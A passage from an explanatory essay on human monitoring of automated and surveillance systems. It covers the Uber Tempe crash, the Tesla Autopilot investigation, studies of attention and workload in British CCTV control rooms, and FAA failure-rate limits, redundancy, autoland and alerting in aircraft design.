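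But the group's first conclusion was that pilots frequently reduce risks themselves, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. Crews dealt with equipment malfunctions on about a fifth of ordinary flights, and such malfunctions almost never lead to an accident. This is strong evidence for keeping pilots on board, but weaker evidence that they can watch continuously, because many malfunctions set off an alert or are obvious to anyone using the equipment.

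### The test-car death in Tempe

Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads with an employee in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movements with each change, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had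 also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, a driver and a colleague who mainly recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave the recording to the driver, with a simpler display to make it easier. The NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard against complacency. A colleague in the next seat would very likely have noticed a driver watching a phone, even with no formal duty to check.

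The car also had a camera facing the driver, and managers could use the recordings to check whether drivers were following the rules, but they rarely did. Recordings can deter drivers from looking at a phone if they expect someone to check, but can't warn them in time to prevent a crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring them in real time.

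### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using the system repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency thought misuse had played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

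NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do. In December 2023, before the investigation ended, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autosteer, the steering function, for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

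When NHTSA closed the case, it opened another to examine whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them. This recall is harder to judge than an ordinary one. An inspector can confirm that a mechanic has replaced a faulty brake hose, but investigators can tell whether a warning makes people watch the road only after many drivers have got used to it.

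### Why drivers have a harder task than pilots

An airline pilot trains for each type of aircraft and regularly returns to a simulator to practise handling failures. A driver can buy a car with partial automation and use it the same day without taking a test. The driver also usually supervises the automation alone, without a colleague whose job includes noticing mistakes.

The biggest difference is probably time. The periods below have different starting points, so they give only a rough comparison.

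| Case | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northwest 188 | Last radio call before losing contact | Crew's next call | 76 minutes |
| Eastern 401 | Altitude tone | Impact | 94 seconds |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnects | Continuous stall warning | 46 seconds |
| Asiana 214 | 500 feet | 200 feet | About 15 seconds |
| Uber test car | Sensors detect the pedestrian | Impact | 5.6 seconds |

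A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels more than 60 metres while its driver looks at a phone for two seconds. Other vehicles may be only a car's length away, whereas controllers keep airliners miles apart in cruise. A driver also has many more hazards to look out for than a pilot does. People in a simulated self-driving car detected fewer hazards as the drive went on.

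Carmakers have a fallback that aircraft designers do not. If a driver does not respond, the car can turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway.

### Steering-wheel prompts and driver-facing cameras

Carmakers first monitored drivers' attention by detecting their hands on the steering wheel. A sensor measures the slight turning force of a hand, and the car issues a warning if it detects none for a set period. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Repeated warnings led him to touch the wheel briefly, but he then failed to respond to a lorry crossing the road ahead.

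The sensor can also miss a light grip on the wheel, and it cannot detect where a driver is looking. The driver in a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, was probably playing a game on his phone. The NTSB concluded that steering force was a poor measure of whether a driver was paying attention.

Prompts change behaviour, but not always as intended. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. The drivers learned to respond to the first warning before it escalated, but kept doing other things between warnings. Train drivers similarly learn to work acknowledgement devices automatically.

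A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention than a steering sensor does, because software can tell when the driver's head or eyes turn away from the road. The camera should catch someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, which the steering sensor will miss. But it cannot show whether a driver who is looking ahead has understood what is there or will act.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly on a test track for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Prompts kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Driver-monitoring cameras can prevent some crashes caused by looking away, but a driver who trusts the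 car too much can still crash while watching the road.

### What crash reports leave out

Crash reports leave out the problems that crews catch in time, and the working group noted that aviation has very few sources of data on what pilots do well. Even the Northwest flight, which hurt nobody, became known in such detail because it was out of contact for more than an hour.

We likewise cannot tell from the 956 crashes NHTSA reviewed whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous. We would also need to know how far people drove with it, on which roads, and how often they would have crashed without it. Even comparing crashes per mile can mislead if people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

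Airline accident rates fell as automation spread, and in 2013 the working group described the rate as the lowest ever. The group attributed this partly to automated systems and partly to better training, procedures and safety data. Flying can become safer even if pilots watch less carefully, as long as automation prevents more accidents than poor supervision causes, so the fall does not show that pilots became better at monitoring.

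Investigators also know that the aircraft was descending towards a swamp, so they can pick out the half-second tone at 1,750 feet. The crew heard it among radio calls and talk about a jammed light. Hindsight makes a warning seem more obvious than it was, and the people who missed it more careless. This bias affects the times and instrument readings much less than it affects a judgement that the crew should have noticed.

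## Field studies of camera control rooms

Investigators reconstruct an airline crash almost second by second, but nobody normally investigates why a camera operator missed a theft. Researchers have sat with operators through ordinary shifts to find out how they watch.

Much of this work took place in Britain around 2000, when the government was paying for hundreds of new camera schemes. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) evaluated 14 of the new systems for the Home Office. The researchers spent 462.5 hours in the control rooms, up to 48 hours in each, and covered every type of shift. They counted an incident whenever an operator followed a target for at least a minute, whatever the target was doing.

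### More cameras than anyone can look at

Dubbeld studied the control room with the most cameras per operator in this literature. It had 1,100 camera views, which three operators shared by day and two at night, according to *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a literature review for a group of Dutch companies and public bodies. The operators looked at each view briefly and switched often. After reporting an incident to the police, they turned straight to other cameras instead of watching the incident until officers arrived, because the other views would have gone unwatched for too long.

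One room in the Home Office study showed pictures from 148 cameras on ten monitors. For *Not the Usual Suspects*, Keval and Sasse (2010) interviewed 13 managers and 38 operators at 13 control rooms. They found too many cameras, too few operators, badly configured equipment and poor recordings. Earlier researchers had reported the same failures, and Keval and Sasse saw no improvement in control room design over the previous decade.

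Assuming that operators check feeds in strict rotation gives a rough estimate of the effect of such ratios. An operator who looks at each of 100 feeds for two seconds takes 200 seconds to check them all. By the formula in the first section, the chance of looking at the right feed at some point during a 20-second incident is (20 + 2)/200, or 11 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of feeds, including those in Dubbeld's control room.

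| Feeds per operator | Time for one round | Chance of looking at the right feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 32 seconds | 69% |
| 100 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 11% |
| 367 (1,100 views, three operators) | About 12 minutes | 3% |
| 550 (1,100 views, two operators) | About 18 minutes | 2% |

Spending only one second on each feed raises the calculated chance that an operator of 100 feeds will be looking at the right one to 21 per cent. But a second may be too short to tell a theft from someone picking up their own bag, so the chance of recognising the incident could rise much less, or fall.

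### Choosing what to watch

Operators favour some cameras over others instead of viewing them all in rotation, and they are right to do so. Suppose an operator with 100 feeds ignores 80 and views the other 20 for two seconds each. A round takes 40 seconds, so the operator has a 55 per cent chance of looking at the right feed during a 20-second incident on a favoured camera. If incidents are spread evenly over all 100 cameras, a fifth of them happen on the favoured ones, and the operator sees 11 per cent of the total, the same as when rotating through every feed. If 70 per cent of incidents happen on the favoured cameras, the operator sees 39 per cent. Watching a subset therefore catches as many incidents on average as watching every feed, and more whenever the operator chooses better than chance. However, people in front of the other 80 cameras get no live protection.

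Operators need to know a place to choose well what to watch. For *Surveying the Scene* (1999), Luff and Heath observed control rooms on the London Underground and concluded that staff actively survey the stations instead of waiting for something to appear. Neyland, whose work Schreibers and colleagues summarise, found that operators separate the normal flow of people from things that seem out of place, and that the same scene can fall into either category. For example, a group standing in a street might attract attention in the middle of the night but does not at midday.

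Gill and Spriggs also found that operators spotted far fewer incidents on fixed cameras than on cameras they could turn and zoom. In three control rooms, operators spotted only 17 incidents on fixed cameras in more than 108 hours, or about one every six hours. In rooms with movable cameras, the average was over 100 incidents in 48 hours, or about two an hour. Operators found fixed cameras boring because they could do nothing with them. But the rooms with fixed cameras also had 13 to 17 cameras for each monitor on the wall, compared with two to five in most of the others, and one of the fixed systems covered car parks, where less may have been happening. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference was due to boredom.

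Operators can learn where to look from outside calls and radio messages. Some control rooms could hear police radio, and some had a radio link to local shops or pubs. Across all the rooms, outside calls and radio messages prompted 26 per cent of incidents, and operators found the other 74 per cent themselves. The share that operators found themselves ranged from 45 to 93 per cent depending on the room, so one operator who said that most jobs came from the police radio may have been right about his own room.

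The police telephoned or radioed the 13 control rooms only 92 times in about 462 hours, roughly once every five hours. Nearly half of these calls came while a police officer was working in the room, although only three of the rooms had officers on any shifts. Officers also taught operators what to look for. In one city centre, they pointed out a bench where pimps sat. An operator said he could have taken the pimps for anybody.

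Schreibers and colleagues cite research by Gill and colleagues which found that operators with more than about 100 views stop searching and react to calls instead. They also write that operators are substantially less likely to detect an incident when they have more than 100 cameras each. An observer in the control room can see operators stop searching, but a detection rate is harder to establish there because it requires knowing about the incidents that operators missed. The figure of 100 is best read as a rough estimate of when the style of work changes, and operators covering a busy city centre might well reach that point with fewer cameras.

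### Quiet places get less than their share

Eleven of the 14 systems that Gill and Spriggs evaluated shared a control room with cameras from other areas. Operators gave the busiest places most of their attention. One residential system had 13 per cent of the cameras in its control room but accounted for 7 per cent of the incidents that operators followed. In three residential areas, operators followed fewer than six incidents in 48 hours.

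Operators watched quiet areas less for several reasons, which reinforced one another. These areas were less interesting to watch, and operators knew less about the streets and crime problems there. Shop and pub radios drew operators' attention to the town centres. In two systems, the cameras covering quieter areas had a separate desk, which stood empty when the control room was short of staff.

Gill and Spriggs thought the neglect of residential areas was probably proportionate to how little happened there. They worried more about quiet town centres. When two towns share a control room, both will have drunken fights at closing time on a Saturday, and the operator will be watching the larger town. One operator who covered several towns was unconcerned because the cameras were always recording. But operators can zoom in only on incidents they notice at the time, so recordings from unwatched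 cameras made poorer evidence.

### Who gets watched

Operators choose which people to watch as well as which places. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong spent 600 hours in three British control rooms in the 1990s and recorded whom operators followed on camera. *UK*, a review of their book by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that operators disproportionately followed men, the young, the working class and black people. Black people were about two and a half times as likely as white people to be followed in one town, and more than one and a half times as likely in an inner-city area. These ratios depend on the researchers' estimates of who was using the streets, which they tried to keep cautious.

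Two of the study's findings suggest that operators followed black people on weaker grounds than other people, rather than simply responding to differences in behaviour. More than a third of the times operators followed someone, they had no apparent reason, and black people were twice as likely as white people to be followed in this way. Black people also made up 32 per cent of those followed but only 14 per cent of those to whom the police were sent. If each police deployment began with an operator following someone, following a black person led to a deployment about a third as often as following anyone else.

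The second finding is less certain than the first. There were only 45 deployments, so 14 per cent is about six. The three control rooms also had different links to the police, and one was inside a police station. If most of the deployments came from a room covering an area with few black residents, the gap could appear even if operators there treated everyone alike. But the researchers heard racist remarks from a minority of operators and negative stereotypes more widely, which makes this explanation less likely.

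Selective watching can also seem justified by its results, because operators discover offences only among the people they follow. If they mostly follow young men in certain clothes, the log will fill with offences by such men. New operators who learn from colleagues and the log will then look for the same people, and shoplifters who look respectable will continue to go unwatched.

This is harder for a manager to check than whether operators favour particular cameras. Police records show where reported crime is concentrated, and a manager can compare those places with the cameras that operators choose. There is no comparable record of how everyone who passed a camera behaved.

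### From noticing to acting

An operator who notices an offence still has to get someone to respond. About a third of the incidents in the Home Office study involved an identifiable offence, and operators reported only a quarter of those to the police, or roughly eight offences for every 100 incidents they followed. Some of the unreported offences were minor or were matters for shop security guards, but the unreported incidents also included a man wielding a knife in a bar and someone trying to break into a metal shed.

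Operators in only three of the 13 rooms could talk to officers in the street by radio. Operators elsewhere telephoned the police control room, and some described watching officers drive past the suspect before the message reached them. One said he had seen someone being beaten up for half an hour while he tried the direct line, and had finally dialled 999. In 600 hours of observation, Norris and Armstrong saw one police deployment for every 13 hours and one arrest for every 50.

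Papale (2023) found similar problems in more recent interviews with 15 operators in the City of Cape Town's control centres, reported in *The role and impact of CCTV operators*. The operators complained of poor relations with the national police. Slow responses, faulty equipment, power cuts and stolen cables also made their work harder. Giving each operator fewer cameras would do little to solve these problems, and operators have less reason to keep watching when their reports lead to no action.

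### Where the limits of 16 and nine come from

Schreibers and colleagues looked at about 40 recent publications and found no limit above the familiar 16 pictures per operator. They trace the lower limit of nine for busy pictures to Wood and Clarke, who worked on road and rail control rooms in Britain. A European standard for security cameras also supports 16, but does not explicitly deal with human abilities.

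The experimental evidence is thin, and reports often leave out picture size, resolution or viewing distance, any of which could change the result. All the experiments used analogue equipment. The only useful field experiments the reviewers found were by Wood and colleagues, who studied objects on the hard shoulder of a motorway, level crossings and incidents in a shopping area. The reviewers considered these too few to generalise from.

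One of these experiments also suggests that the limits may be too high for some tasks. Ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder, either in one picture at a time or in four at once on the same screen. They detected the objects more reliably in single pictures, although checking them one by one took somewhat longer. Since four pictures were already worse than one, 16 are unlikely to be safe for finding small, still objects.

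The limits of nine and 16 pictures also match the two numbers used in Tickner and Poulton's 1973 experiment, though the guidance may not be based on it. Observers in that experiment missed some incidents even with nine pictures, so keeping to either limit does not make watching reliable. Nine and 16 pictures also fill a three-by-three and a four-by-four grid on a screen, so convenience may partly explain why the limits are still used.

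Later guidance has moved away from counting pictures. Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, calls existing advice scarce and grades each of his recommendations by the strength of its evidence. Designers following *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, a draft standard from 2018, would count scenes, meaning sets of related pictures that an operator watches for a single purpose. Four views of one level crossing would count as one scene, and views of four unrelated streets as four. This is closer to how people watch, since the operator has only one situation to understand at the crossing. But it makes the limit harder to enforce, because two designers could divide the same cameras into different scenes.

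The draft standard also limits intense monitoring to 20 to 30 minutes before a five-minute break. Less intense monitoring can continue for three hours at a stretch and six hours a day. The three-hour and six-hour limits are no better supported than the limit of 16 pictures. Schreibers and colleagues found the same figures in Wood and Clarke, who said only that some sources suggested them.

### What it would cost to follow the advice

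A network of 1,000 cameras needs 63 operators on duty if each watches 16 feeds. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.8 people working 35-hour weeks. The network therefore needs about 300 operators, not counting cover for leave and illness.

Stricter rules push the number up quickly.

| Rule | Operators on duty | People employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 feeds each | 63 | About 300 |
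| 16 feeds each, with a five-minute break after every 20 minutes | 79 | About 380 |
| 9 feeds each | 112 | About 540 |

Under the first of these rules, Dubbeld's control room would have needed 69 operators at a time instead of two or three. No plausible increase in a town's security budget would pay for that many. A town can save money by staffing the room only when crime is most common, as six of the 13 control rooms in the Home Office study did. Watching the 1,000 cameras for eight hours a day would still take about 100 people.

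Many of the extra operators would have very little to see. An operator who watched only a residential system like the three quietest in the Home Office study might see just one person worth following for a minute in an eight-hour shift. Closer watching would reveal more, but probably not enough to prevent boredom.

Whether the ratio of cameras to operators matters depends on what the cameras are for. Gill and Spriggs compared two well-designed systems in which each operator had a large number of cameras. One was meant to reduce drunken disorder in a town. Its operators had to see fights and send the police, and the high ratio undermined this. The other covered car parks with several hundred cameras and had the largest effect on crime of any system in the study. It worked by deterring thieves and giving the police good recordings, so it hardly mattered that few people were watching. A town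 trying to reduce disorder could concentrate its operators on a few streets at closing time, or buy software that chooses which pictures they see.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

The Home Office study counted an event as an incident only if an operator followed it, so it excluded robberies on unwatched screens. It also excluded very brief events, such as a bag-snatching that an operator saw but that was over in ten seconds. The finding that operators identified 74 per cent of incidents themselves therefore measures how often they began watching without being alerted by someone else, not how many of all incidents they detected. For example, an operator who found three fights alone, followed a fourth after hearing about it on the radio and missed 40 others would score 75 per cent.

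The same gap makes commercial claims impossible to check. A monitoring company told the trade publication IFSEC Global that it had never missed a criminal incident, but it cannot rule out misses that no customer reported.

A control room could estimate its detection rate from crimes that people report independently. Suppose shopkeepers and passers-by report 50 offences that happened in view of a working camera, and the logs show that operators had already noticed ten of them. That is a fifth, but the rate for all offences on camera is probably lower, because an offence that a passer-by notices and reports is likely to be more conspicuous than the rest, and a drug deal usually has no victim to report it.

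A manager who wants to count offences that nobody reports has to pay someone to search a random sample of recordings. At one offence per camera per month, a reviewer would have to watch about 730 hours of recordings, on average, to find one. The search would still miss anything that happened while the camera was pointing elsewhere. Gill and Spriggs found that some cameras on automatic tours had recorded part of an incident and then turned away at the vital moment.

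## How aircraft are engineered to need less watching

Aircraft designers have more options than a council that cannot pay for enough camera operators and has little except its recordings to rely on. They can build a machine that seldom fails, give it a second machine as backup, and add an alarm for the failures that still need a pilot. Regulators decide how many of these protections a design needs based on how bad each failure would be and how often it could happen.

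### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts system failures by their worst effects. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. There is no limit on how often failures with no effect on safety may occur.

| Class | Effect | Highest average rate, per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
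| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people killed or badly hurt | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit for each catastrophic aircraft failure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years).

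A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening in the fleet's life. If all 100 assumed failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine catastrophic accidents. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

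No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate of catastrophic failures from the failure rates of the parts. Those rates are imprecise enough that the FAA tolerates a result up to three times the limit. With narrow exceptions, the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This rule is the main reason aircraft carry two or three copies of critical systems.

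Software does not fit the calculation well because it does not wear out. A programming error is present in every copy from the first day and has an effect only when the right conditions arise. Complex systems have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so the FAA accepts a disciplined process of writing, checking and testing requirements. The process has to be stricter for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. It is good evidence that the developers were careful, but it does not measure how often the software will fail.

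### When a pilot counts as a safeguard

A manufacturer may count the crew's response as part of the protection against a failure, but under the FAA's guidance it must check that the aircraft gives the crew an indication of the failure, that they will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make this judgement together, and may need to confirm it in a simulator. The crew's task must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety work.

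The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If specialists find that pilots would recognise a failure and would not be overloaded, the analysis treats the correct response as certain. Otherwise, the analysis does not count on the pilots' response, and the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and Schooler tested missed a quarter of their altitude callouts. An alert would have caught some of those lapses, but alerts do not solve everything. In a related test, all the airspeed displays gave the same false reading. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, yet 15 of 16 followed the reading until the stall warning sounded. The FAA tells manufacturers not to use crew action as a substitute for sound design, but it gives them no way to represent a crew response that works three times out of four.

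Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. The FAA mostly assigns this job to another machine. It treats the loss of an alert as a separate failure, normally a major one. If a failure would be catastrophic without an alert, the combination of that failure and the loss of its alert must occur less than once in a billion hours. The FAA also says designers should use automatic monitors to detect hidden faults wherever practical, and it calls periodic checks by crews or mechanics an undesirable substitute.

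Some faults remain hidden. If a backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, the main system must fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both at one in a billion per hour. A backup is much less useful than its failure rate suggests if mechanics find its faults only at the next annual inspection.

### Why independence decides the result

A channel is a complete set of sensors, computer and power supply that can do a job alone. Suppose a channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and an uncorrected failure is catastrophic. Suppose also that a person watching it misses one failure in four, a figure borrowed from the altitude callouts for illustration. The channel and the person together then fail 2.5 times in a million hours, which is 2,500 times the limit.

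Now replace the person with a second channel that takes over automatically. If the two are fully independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. That is ten times better than the limit. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a power cut, both fail together about once in 10 million hours. In general, the rate is roughly

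λ² + βλ,

where λ is the failure rate of one channel and β is the share of its failures that also affect the other. For any realistic β, the second term is much larger than the first.

| Arrangement | Catastrophic failures per hour |
| --- | --- |
| One channel and a person who misses one failure in four | 1 in 400,000 |
| One channel and a person who misses one in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two fully independent channels | 1 in 10 billion |
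| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two channels, 1% shared, and a person who misses one in four | About 1 in 40 million |

If 1 per cent of failures disable both channels, the second channel therefore protects about as well as a person who catches 99 failures in 100. A third identical channel would add almost nothing, because the shared cause would disable it too. To meet the limit with two channels, the designers would have to reduce the shared failures to about one in every 11,000 failures.

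People and machines can also fail from the same cause. A pilot who reads the same false airspeed as the autopilot is not an independent check on it, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic.

Much of certification involves looking for shared causes of failure. The FAA's list includes fires, leaking fluids, lost power supplies, bad maintenance, and a sensor that feeds several systems at once. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft to make sure that damage there cannot disable both a system and its backup. Separate wiring and power supplies deal with most physical causes, but a programming error will still affect two identical computers at the same moment.

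Some manufacturers respond by using computers of different designs. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and separately written software. The benefit is limited because programmers working separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

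### An automatic landing, step by step

Landing in thick fog is the hardest case for these ideas, because the pilots may not see the runway in time to land by hand. Designers can choose between two kinds of automatic system. A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft in trim, so that it does not lurch while the pilots take over. A fail-operational system finishes the landing without their help after any single fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* gives the current criteria for both.

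In one common arrangement, three autopilot channels follow two radio beams from the ground. One beam marks the centreline of the runway, and the other marks a descent path of about three degrees. Each channel independently calculates how the controls should move.

Monitors continually compare the three results. No two sensors agree exactly, so the monitors act only when a difference stays above a set size for a set time. If designers set the limit too tightly, the monitors will disconnect healthy channels, but if they set it too loosely, a faulty channel can push the aircraft off its path before anything stops it.

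Suppose one channel begins to command a steeper descent. The other two agree, so the monitors disconnect the one that differs. The aircraft stays on the beam, and the pilots see that the system has lost some redundancy.

If a channel fails above the alert height, the crew abandon the approach and climb away, according to the definition in the FAA's 1999 guidance, because they have time to do so and another fault would leave them with much less protection. If it fails below that height, the remaining channels complete the landing. The FAA's 1971 guidance already allowed the remaining automatic system to fly the last part of the descent and the touchdown. A US Air Force manual chapter, *Category II and III ILS*, puts the alert height at 100 feet, and the current FAA criteria assess fail-operational systems from 200 feet down.

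A single failure can matter less near the ground because little time remains for a second one. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute covers the last 200 feet in about 17 seconds. A channel that fails once in 100,000 hours has about a one in 21 million chance of failing in that time. Climbing away so close to the runway also has risks, especially if the wheels touch the ground.

If the two surviving channels then disagree, there is no majority to show which is right. Both disconnect, and the system has become fail-passive. Other aircraft use two pairs of channels. If the members of one pair disagree, that pair disconnects and the other pair lands the aircraft.

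Near the runway, the autopilot lines up the nose with the centreline, raises it to slow the descent, and lands the aircraft. The FAA considers a landing after a fault safe if the aircraft touches down between 200 and 3,000 feet beyond the start of the runway, with its outer wheels within 70 feet of the centreline. Some systems also steer the aircraft until it has slowed to taxiing speed.

Below 200 feet, a fail-operational system that warns the crew must not lose all ability to land more than about once in 10 million hours. If it gives no warning, the limit is about once in a billion hours, because the pilots cannot respond to the loss. The pilots must still be able to disconnect the autopilot and land or climb away, but they don't have to work out within seconds which of three computers is wrong.

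The manufacturer demonstrates part of this in about 100 approaches in the real aircraft. At least 95 per cent of them must end in a landing, so a system that often abandons the approach will not pass, even if it does so safely. A hundred approaches are too few to test for events that happen once in a billion hours, so the case for those depends on simulation, the failure analysis and the assumption of independence. The FAA also warns that fitting two fail-passive systems does not necessarily produce a fail-operational one. An autopilot backed by a head-up display, which projects guidance for landing by hand, qualifies only if the manufacturer shows that a pilot can take over and land within the same limits.

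### Alerts and the cost of false ones

Most hazards in flight have no backup channel that can handle them, so designers give the crew an alert instead. The FAA requires any warning that calls for immediate action to rouse the crew, and to come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the accident. The half-second tone in the Eastern Air Lines cockpit in 1972 probably would not have been rousing enough.

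US airliners have carried ground proximity warning systems since the 1970s. The original systems measured the height above the ground directly below, so they often gave little notice of a steep mountainside ahead. Newer systems, introduced in the 1990s, compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. They typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted collision and a warning to pull up about half a minute before.

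Collision warning equipment exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft, then instructs them to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two sets coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but this works only if both crews obey. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told a Russian crew to descend just before their equipment instructed them to climb. They followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its equipment instructed, and 71 people died in the collision. Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself.

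When a danger is rare, even a very accurate alert can be false most of the times it goes off. Suppose a terrain warning never misses a real threat and goes off falsely once in 10,000 flight hours, while a crew is about to hit the ground once in a million hours. The warning will be false 100 times for each time it is right. A pilot who checks the map before pulling up will nearly always find that the warning was false, but when the threat is real, the check will delay the pull-up by several seconds that matter. This may partly explain why crews in the incidents the BEA reviewed dismissed stall warnings as false.

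| False alerts | Real threats | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in a million hours | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in a million hours | 9% |
| 1 in a million hours | 1 in a million hours | 50% |

Too many false alerts can also lead an organisation to switch off the equipment. On Guam, the FAA had restricted a ground-based system that warns controllers when aircraft fly too low, because it produced so many nuisance alerts. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill short of the runway there, and 228 people died. The NTSB listed the restriction among the contributing factors.

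Designers have a few ways to reduce nuisance alerts without missing more real threats. Better information helps, as the terrain map did. Designers can also suppress alerts when a distraction would be more dangerous than the fault, such as during takeoff. Waiting longer before alerting also removes many false alerts, but it leaves the crew less time to respond. An automatic system that acts without the pilot can wait much longer, because it doesn't have to leave time for the pilot to get over surprise and doubt.

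### Machines that act without waiting

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On an Airbus A320 with all its systems working, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only the steepest safe angle, so the wing does not stall. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it. The Airbus approach protects better against a pilot's panic, while Boeing's lets the pilot override the computer if it is wrong.

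The computer can be wrong even with three sensors. In October 2008, one of three data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Australian investigators found that the flight control software could not handle spikes with a particular spacing. The software twice pushed the nose down in cruise, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring more than 100. The crew landed safely, and Airbus rewrote the software. The software's protections also switch off when the computers detect unreliable data, as happened on Air France 447.

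Fighter jets have the most drastic automatic intervention, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. To avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at the last instant. Defence Blog reports that the pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

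Acting at the last instant keeps false interventions rare. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. The system waits until almost every pilot would have acted, so any further delay is good evidence that the pilot has not noticed the ground or cannot respond.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and 26 per cent of F-16 losses, according to an Air Force estimate reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. At that rate, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths but only about a quarter of aircraft losses, because pilots can eject in many of the other crashes.

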